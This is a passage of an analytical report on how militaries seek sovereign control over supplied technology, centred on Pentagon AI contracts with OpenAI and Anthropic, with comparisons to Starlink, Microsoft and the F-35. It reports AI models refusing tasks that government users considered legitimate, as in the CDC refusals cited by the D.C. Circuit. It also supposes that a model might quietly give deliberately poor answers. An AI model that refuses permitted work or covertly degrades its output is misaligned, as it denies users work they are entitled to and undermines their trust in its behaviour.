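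Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, thought the papers cast doubt on the limits companies said they had placed on the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI were still talking about firm lines against autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mentioned "autonomous systems". That phrase could cover a supply drone as well as a weapon that picks its own targets, so it alone does not show that either company crossed its line. Outsiders can conclude little from a company's public statements without seeing the full contract.

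### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents seemed to show what the Pentagon wanted from a government version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, that provides for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version of P00003.

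OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document looked like an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct one without giving a date, and the Pentagon does not appear to have produced it since.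 The contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

Evans's denial goes further than Bliss's. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to such language, whereas Bliss's statement would be true even if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February before another version replaced it. The explanation that this was a draft is plausible, because government offices sometimes release the wrong file, but the signatures of 6 February count against it unless several different texts carried the same label.

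OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, and neither side disputes this. The meaning of "minimal" is less clear. Khlaaf thought it probably meant few safeguards or none, but it might have meant a model that does lawful military work without objecting. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, although an armed force at war may lawfully do this and a targeting tool has to. The document does not list the requests the Pentagon had in mind, so either reading is possible. Khlaaf was also uneasy about companies setting such limits at all, because decisions about the conduct of war are the state's responsibility.

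### The "any lawful use" order

In his January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the military may use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier cannot add limits of its own.

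When OpenAI announced its first Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it said that all uses had to be consistent with its own policies and guidelines. According to Defense One (2026), the new clause instead requires a use of AI to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a use was lawful. Supporters of the clause can argue that officials should make this decision, because they answer to elected leaders and a software company does not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected, in an email to the Pentagon, that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies might lawfully buy scattered personal data that no human staff could piece together, and then have a model do it. Whether "any lawful use" is a meaningful limit depends on how well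 the law covers such cases. Some of the limits are also rules that the Pentagon sets for itself and can change.

Hegseth also banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. The ban affects training, where the supplier has most influence over an installed model. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Dalton, a critic, called the deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

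The order bound officials, but the companies still had to sign agreements, and Google and xAI did so quickly. The Intercept reports that both reached follow-up agreements for classified networks after Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, and that neither company answered its questions about the contracts. The Pentagon's notice of 1 May said its agreements with these and other companies were for "lawful operational use". Anthropic's head of policy said Hegseth had told the company in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and the government did not dispute this account. Google and xAI therefore probably accepted the clause with few conditions, although the text of their classified agreements could show otherwise.

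### OpenAI's terms for classified networks

OpenAI signed on 27 February and has disclosed much more than the other two. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses and argues that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The arrangement it describes differs from Claude Gov on almost every point of control.

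| | Claude Gov, as the court described it | The classified service, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Live safeguards | Risk scores that block nothing | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Supplier's view of use | None | Cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" |
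| Permitted uses | Those the usage policy allows | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and other high-stakes decisions |

A classifier here is software that labels prompts or answers as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI says its classifiers let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its three lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and says it does not supply models without safety training. It also says other developers had removed safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov supports this claim only on live monitoring. If the rest of OpenAI's account is right, the company has more technical control over its model than Anthropic had.

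The published clauses are weaker than the summary. The promise that the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where the law or the department's rules require human control. If the department relaxed its rules for a situation that no law covers, the clause as written would apparently stop applying there. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The quoted text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the current directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

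OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It is less of an obstacle for a weapon that stays connected, which could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

The clauses on surveillance changed within days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new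 agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the parties had agreed on the additions by 3 March but had not formally signed them. Evans said in September that the restrictions were in the signed agreement. The new wording covers only deliberate surveillance, so it would probably not cover information about Americans that the military gathers while pursuing someone else.

The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, leaving the public to take the company's word for the rest. The papers released in September did little to fix this, because the government had blacked out the oversight section. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the deal as "definitely rushed".

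OpenAI set out its position at greater length in its 2026 principles for national security work. They do not rule out offensive operations or help with targeting, but they require "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the targeting process. A human need not approve every action of a weapon, so long as people decide the type of target, the area and the duration in advance. The company also accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It probably could not independently verify the Pentagon's conduct there unless its cleared staff can see more than the company as a whole.

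Any software that can enforce these limits can also block a military request, and Hegseth had said he would not tolerate that from a supplier. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's safeguards because the limits they enforce mostly follow existing law and policy, or because it needed a replacement for Claude quickly. Either way, it signed an agreement that, by OpenAI's account, leaves the supplier in control of software between the user and the model.

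President Trump then made the rule stricter. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, agencies must ensure that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum's policies would probably become contract requirements.

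Claude Gov, as the court described it, would meet that technical requirement, because Anthropic could not disable or change an installed copy. OpenAI's service meets it less clearly, because the company could update a classifier to block requests it had previously let through. The arrangement might still comply if the Pentagon has to approve each update, and the blacked-out section on system oversight could contain such a condition.

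## What militaries mean by sovereign control

Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified service give the Pentagon different kinds of control, since Anthropic's limits were only contractual and OpenAI, by its own account, also runs safety software. Anyone who wants to know which arrangement gives the buyer more sovereign control has to split the idea into parts. There are six:

1. Authority over use: the military decides which lawful tasks it uses the system for, and the supplier has no veto.
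2. Continuity: nobody outside can switch the system off, slow it down or let it lapse while the military needs it.
3. Trust in behaviour: the system does what its users expect, without hidden refusals, sabotage or unannounced changes.
4. Secrecy: the supplier cannot see what the military does with the system.
5. Freedom to modify: the military may test and alter the system itself.
6. Renewal: the military can get a better version when the present one ages, whether from the same supplier, from another or from its own staff.

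A supplier that vetoes one task may keep the system running for every other, whereas a cut-off can stop all of them for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as a quarrel between governments. When a model openly refuses a request, the customer loses some authority over how the system is used. If the model deliberately gives a poor answer instead, the user may never notice, so the problem is whether the customer can trust the system's answers.

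The Pentagon and Britain's Ministry of Defence have each described part of what sovereign control means. The Pentagon's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful applications concerns authority over use. President Trump's June memorandum also addressed continuity and, in part, trust. The British ministry said its forces used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for "welfare purposes" such as troops' personal communications, but not for sensitive military communications, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025). These are policies on particular products rather than formal definitions.

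### Data location, ownership and the "sovereign cloud"

Vendors also use the word "sovereign", usually for cloud services. A typical "sovereign cloud" keeps the customer's data in the customer's country, and may restrict administration to local staff or let the customer hold the encryption keys. These measures mainly improve secrecy. Continuity depends on how long the local staff could keep the service running if the vendor stopped sending updates or renewing licences. Running a model on such a cloud doesn't change which requests it refuses or which developer supplies the next version.

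Storing data domestically achieves less. It makes the files harder for a foreign court to reach, but the company that runs the data centre can still suspend the account.

Domestic ownership gives a government more leverage, because it can regulate or sue a company on its own territory, but the company can still threaten to stop supplying it. In 2025, during a feud with Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to decommission a spacecraft that the United States relied on to carry astronauts. Musk retracted the threat, but Insurance Journal reports that NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice to end the contract. Anthropic, which set limits on military use of its AI, is also an American company.

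### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink resembles a hosted AI model because the army holds the terminals while the supplier runs the network. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, and Poland had bought about half of them. Ukrainian troops use the terminals to talk to commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive to retake territory around Kherson, Musk ordered a cut in Starlink coverage there and in some other Russian-held areas, three people familiar with the command told Reuters. SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said this caused an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav to fail, although Ukraine later retook the town. The three people thought Musk feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. SpaceX called the report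 inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written earlier in 2025, "We would never do such a thing."

If the report is right, continuity failed. Authority over use was also in doubt. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. Trust suffered because soldiers who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or someone's decision.

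Ukraine kept using Starlink. A minister publicly expressed trust in the service, and Ukrainian forces later fitted its antennas to bomber drones and sea drones. In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for coverage in Ukraine, under a contract that the research firm Quilty Space valued at $537 million. Pentagon funding may have looked safer than relying on one businessman's goodwill, but it left Ukraine dependent on the US government as well as on SpaceX.

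On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones were losing their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and the day after it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Several operations failed. The limits also hampered interceptor drones, which have to fly fast to catch Russian attack drones.

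Accounts conflict over who imposed the limits. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian refineries, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk first said that the government controlled Starshield and decided its limits. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* then attributed the decision to Musk. Musk later wrote, "We simply enforced our terms," and described closing a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes, according to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026).

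What a buyer should do depends on the cause. If Musk's later account is correct, SpaceX vetoed a use of its service, and Ukraine could try to negotiate better terms. If the White House gave the order, it withheld a service to change Ukraine's policy, and better terms with SpaceX would probably not have prevented that.

Starlink returned to full speed in Ukraine on 24 October. Ukraine's defence ministry credited "direct dialogue" and President Volodymyr Zelensky's firm stance (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). Two days earlier, the ministry had signed an agreement with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore a separate satellite network (Averre, 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*). Some Ukrainians were already working on another network before the restrictions, and had launched its first test satellite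 on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October.

Other countries' militaries are also "scrambling for alternatives" to Starlink, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that a CA$2.3 billion contract for Telesat's Lightspeed network supports Canada's plans for secure satellite communications. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its planned network, IRIS², until 2029. OneWeb, a Franco-British network and Starlink's main rival, already has more than 600 satellites, but Starlink terminals cannot connect to it. Switching would mean replacing thousands of terminals, a satellite consultant explained in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026). OneWeb is also preparing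 to launch its first 32 replacement satellites on a SpaceX rocket, so it depends partly on Musk's company to renew its network.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

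The unit lost authority over use and, as a result, continuity of the services concerned. It kept only some of its secrecy. Smith said that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files and had worked from its own business records, such as financial statements and emails. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A supplier that cannot read a customer's data can still learn enough to enforce its terms, especially once journalists have told it what to look for. Keeping the files in Israel would not have helped if Microsoft had still run the data centre.

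The customer was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli intelligence. It appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon could in principle do what Microsoft did, so the unit would still depend on an outside supplier. It may have thought that Amazon was less likely to object, or that it could easily move again. A model that staff use inside other software is harder to replace than stored files, and the Pentagon took about half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude.

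### The intelligence pause of March 2025

Governments also cut off their customers. The United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 5 March 2025, shortly after halting military aid. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Trump "had a real question" about Zelensky's commitment to the peace process, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Freezes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2025). That explanation had nothing to do with how Ukraine used the intelligence, so no promise about use would have prevented the interruption.

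Ukraine could not rely for long on the intelligence it had already received, because information about where Russian units are soon goes out of date. Just Security warned that in wartime even marginal reductions in sharing can significantly impair a country's ability to defend itself. Ukraine regained access by making a political concession. At talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, it agreed to an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and Washington agreed to resume both aid and intelligence sharing, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

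Nineteen months later, Ukraine still had no substitute for some of this intelligence. In October 2026 Zelensky said that, for the second night running, no partner had warned Ukraine of a Russian ballistic missile attack on Kyiv. American officials had threatened to withhold such warnings, but Trump said the sharing continued. The United States has satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. Marc DeVore of the think tank Chatham House told Reuters, "There is nothing equivalent in Europe."

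The missing warnings are a problem of trust in behaviour. Kyiv cannot easily tell whether Washington withheld a warning or never produced one. Users of a hosted model would be in a similar position if the supplier quietly made it worse at certain tasks, because they would see a bad answer but not the reason for it.

### The F-35

Around the time of the pause, a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it sells to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied it on 18 March 2025, saying "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, says twenty countries have signed on to the programme. Breaking Defense (2025) took the denial as a sign of real concern abroad about how Washington was running the programme.

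Buyers can have little independence even if the office's denial is true. Virtually all F-35s need proprietary support from the US government and American contractors, according to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. That support includes software for maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Tyler Rogoway of TWZ wrote that an exported weapon without support "will wither away", and that more advanced weapons degrade faster.

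Foreign operators of the F-35 lack the freedom to modify it. According to National Security Journal, they may not carry out independent tests or modifications that could endanger the aircraft's functions. They also have little control over renewal, because a buyer that cannot alter the aircraft has to wait for American upgrades. The one exception is Israel, which is allowed to operate a fully independent system for its own version of the jet, as The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) notes. The limits on other buyers are therefore terms of sale, which Washington could relax.

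Most of these buyers complained but stayed with the F-35. In March 2025, Gizmodo reported that Canada's prime minister was reviewing the country's F-35 contract and that Portugal's defence minister had also voiced doubts about the jet. Aviation Week's *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats* reports that Denmark later finalised an order for 16 more, despite tensions with Washington over Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Switzerland now expects about 30 jets instead of 36, but that is because keeping all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs, as Larson (2026) reports in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*.

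### Getting some parts without the others

A supplier cannot easily take back a jet in a Danish hangar or a set of model weights on a military server, but both lose value unless somebody improves them.

A military that installs weights on its own isolated machines gains continuity, because the model will run for as long as there are chips, power and staff. It also gains secrecy, because its requests never reach the developer. It can test the unchanging model for as long as it likes, which helps it trust the model's behaviour, although tests may miss something the developer trained into it. Authority over use and freedom to modify depend more on the licence. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon had continuity and secrecy, but Anthropic's usage policy still limited how it could use the model.

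Having a model's weights installed does not guarantee a military access to later versions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-weight models do not solve this problem, because security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing them as their capabilities approach levels that could threaten national security. Countries that relied on the releases would then fall further behind. The paper also warns against basing defence plans on models whose licences may rule out military use. An army that already held the weights could ignore a licence in an emergency, so the loss of future versions seems the more serious risk.

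With a hosted service, by contrast, the customer can use a new model as soon as the supplier offers it, but can lose it just as quickly. The Pentagon is trying to get both continuity and access to new models by putting models on its own networks and making agreements with several developers. A smaller customer could put models on its own networks more easily than it could secure several agreements, because it has less power to make developers compete for its business.

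### Dependence that militaries accept

Full sovereign control of a frontier model is probably out of reach for almost every country. Even a state that trained its own model would probably need foreign chips, and it might need foreign rockets to launch its satellites. The United States itself depends on SpaceX, with which it has about $22 billion in contracts. If militaries already accept this much dependence, they might also accept an internationally governed supplier. In that case, premise 2, that militaries demand sovereign control, would be false.

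One reply is that militaries accept dependence selectively, because they value some of the six parts of control more than others. The Pentagon puts authority over use near the top. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this priority for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government against Anthropic in court. Thayer argues that the people most accountable to the public should define the terms of war, and that a company that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Yet the Pentagon accepts dependence on companies for renewal because it wants new models quickly.

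European officials have stressed other parts of sovereign control. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, wants duplicate systems in wartime so that "if one fails, you can still use the other", which costs more but provides continuity. In Italy, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views said the country needed assurances that Musk could not shut Starlink down and "especially that he can't access the data". Denmark's new F-35 order suggests that the country values the jet's performance more than the freedom to modify it. Priorities can also change with the task, as they do for the British ministry, which separates welfare communications from sensitive ones.

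These rankings are hard to infer from behaviour because buyers seldom have a free choice. Ukraine kept using Starlink after 2022, but nothing else worked as well, so this is poor evidence that it was content with the terms. Denmark and Unit 8200 are better evidence. Denmark could have bought European fighters, though it would then have had to run two kinds of jet, but it chose a supplier that could later stop serving it. Unit 8200 could have tried to store its data on its own machines, but it reportedly planned to rely on a supplier that could also stop serving it.

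Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that militaries insist on all six parts. The cases better fit a narrower version, in which militaries tolerate a supplier's power to cut them off until they expect the supplier to use it. They then try to stop depending on that supplier, even if that means depending on another one. Whether militaries would rely on an internationally governed supplier would depend largely on how often they expected it to refuse them.

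The table compares the three ways of supplying a model on each part of sovereign control.

| Part | The developer hosts the model | A cloud company hosts it | The military installs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over use | Weak: the developer can block requests | Weak: both companies can set terms | Stronger: nobody outside can block a request, but a contract may forbid some uses and the model may refuse others |
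| Continuity | Weak: the developer can withdraw access | Depends on the cloud company, and is stronger on an isolated government network | Strong while chips, power and staff last |
| Trust in behaviour | Weak: the model may change between tests | Better if the customer can keep a fixed version | Better: the model stays the same, though its training may remain unknown |
| Secrecy | Weak unless the contract and the design keep the developer out | Partial: the cloud company has at least the account records | Strong on an isolated network |
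| Freedom to modify | Limited to the fine-tuning on offer | Limited to the fine-tuning on offer | Strong if the licence and any encryption allow it |
| Renewal | Strong while the developer is willing | Strong while both companies are willing | Weak: the military needs new weights from a supplier, or must train its own |

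## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic's only control over an installed copy of Claude was a contract that ruled out certain uses, and in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon decided that even this was unacceptable. The dispute is the clearest test of premise 2, that militaries demand sovereign control, because it was mostly about authority over use. The Pentagon already had the model on its own networks and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, had only praised its performance. The dispute is also unusually well documented because, after Anthropic sued, the government put its internal memoranda and three months of emails between the two sides on the public record.

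### The two limits

The dispute began when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The latter broadly means letting weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

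Dario Amodei negotiated for Anthropic and Emil Michael for the Pentagon. On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he thought existing law had gaps, and Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

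Anthropic based the limits on its values as well as on concerns about reliability. It told the court that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Better models might have resolved the concerns about reliability but not this objection, so the Pentagon had reason to think that at least one of the limits was permanent.

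Both limits were already in force when the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. In court, the government gave no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026. His main complaint was that Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law did, and that the company therefore "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". On this view, even a sensible limit is objectionable, because officials who answer to an elected president should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and a supplier with a say in that decision takes over part of their job. Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one that remains a supplier while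 keeping control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, described this as an offer to permit exceptions. A military would understandably see it differently, because it can plan around a fixed rule, but having to phone for an exception gives a company executive a part in its decisions during a crisis.

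The department also complained that it no longer trusted the maker of a model it could not fully inspect. Michael wrote that during the talks the risk had grown from manageable to "an unacceptable national security threat". He blamed the contract terms, Anthropic's dealings with the press, and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the question to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use,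 and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had a veto is stronger than its complaint that it could not trust the company. The contract did limit what the military could do, whereas the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could cut off Claude during an operation. Still, a military will worry when a supplier asks how its product was used in a secret raid, even if the supplier is only curious.

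### From negotiation to designation

Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Lin found the private talks consistently respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. The public exchanges were rougher. In January, the month Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports described the talks and quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

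Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

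Lin considered the two threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are more consistent if Hegseth's aim was control, because either would have ended Anthropic's say over how the military used its model. A department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. The Defense Production Act threat therefore suggests that Hegseth was more concerned about Anthropic's veto than about sabotage.

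Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He directed the department to designate the company and declared that no firm doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with it. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day.

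The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's memorandum is dated the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination the day after that, on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". The company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington. In the first week of March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

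Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's order, though the work affected had little to do with how the armed forces fight. The Treasury stopped using Claude, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which an excluded company can petition within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other law, section 3252, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban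 on dealings with contractors. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or otherwise subvert a national security system | The list is broader and includes "manipulate" |
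| Other actions at issue | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement channels, without using either law. The designations also affected contractors who had built Claude into their own products for the military, although Lin noted that ordinary rules seemed to cover many of those cases too.

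The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended the actions before her while the case went on, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the 2018 designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the refusal left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

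### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to address covert acts, such as a supplier inserting malicious code into a military system. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and a vendor does not become a potential adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions. Once the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than rival models, the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was the department's distrust of the company.

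The court also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had called the company arrogant and Trump had called it "radical left". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. The records contained no supply chain concerns about Anthropic dating from before the dispute became public. Lin also thought that officials would not have told Anthropic a deal was close if they had feared it would commit sabotage.

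The department also handled the procedure poorly. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated the conclusion but gave no reasons. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

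At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The case also troubled some people sympathetic to business and defence. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making "flimsy allegations" of security threats and attacking companies on social media.

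Lin objected to the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic, but she did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or accept the two limits. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic had said the same when it offered to help with a transition. The ruling therefore leaves open how much control a military should demand from a supplier.

### The September ruling for the Pentagon

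A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

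On this reading, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users asked for. At least one such episode, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model and not the government version, Claude Gov. It is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave, but it shows that a supplier's training can block work that the customer considers legitimate.

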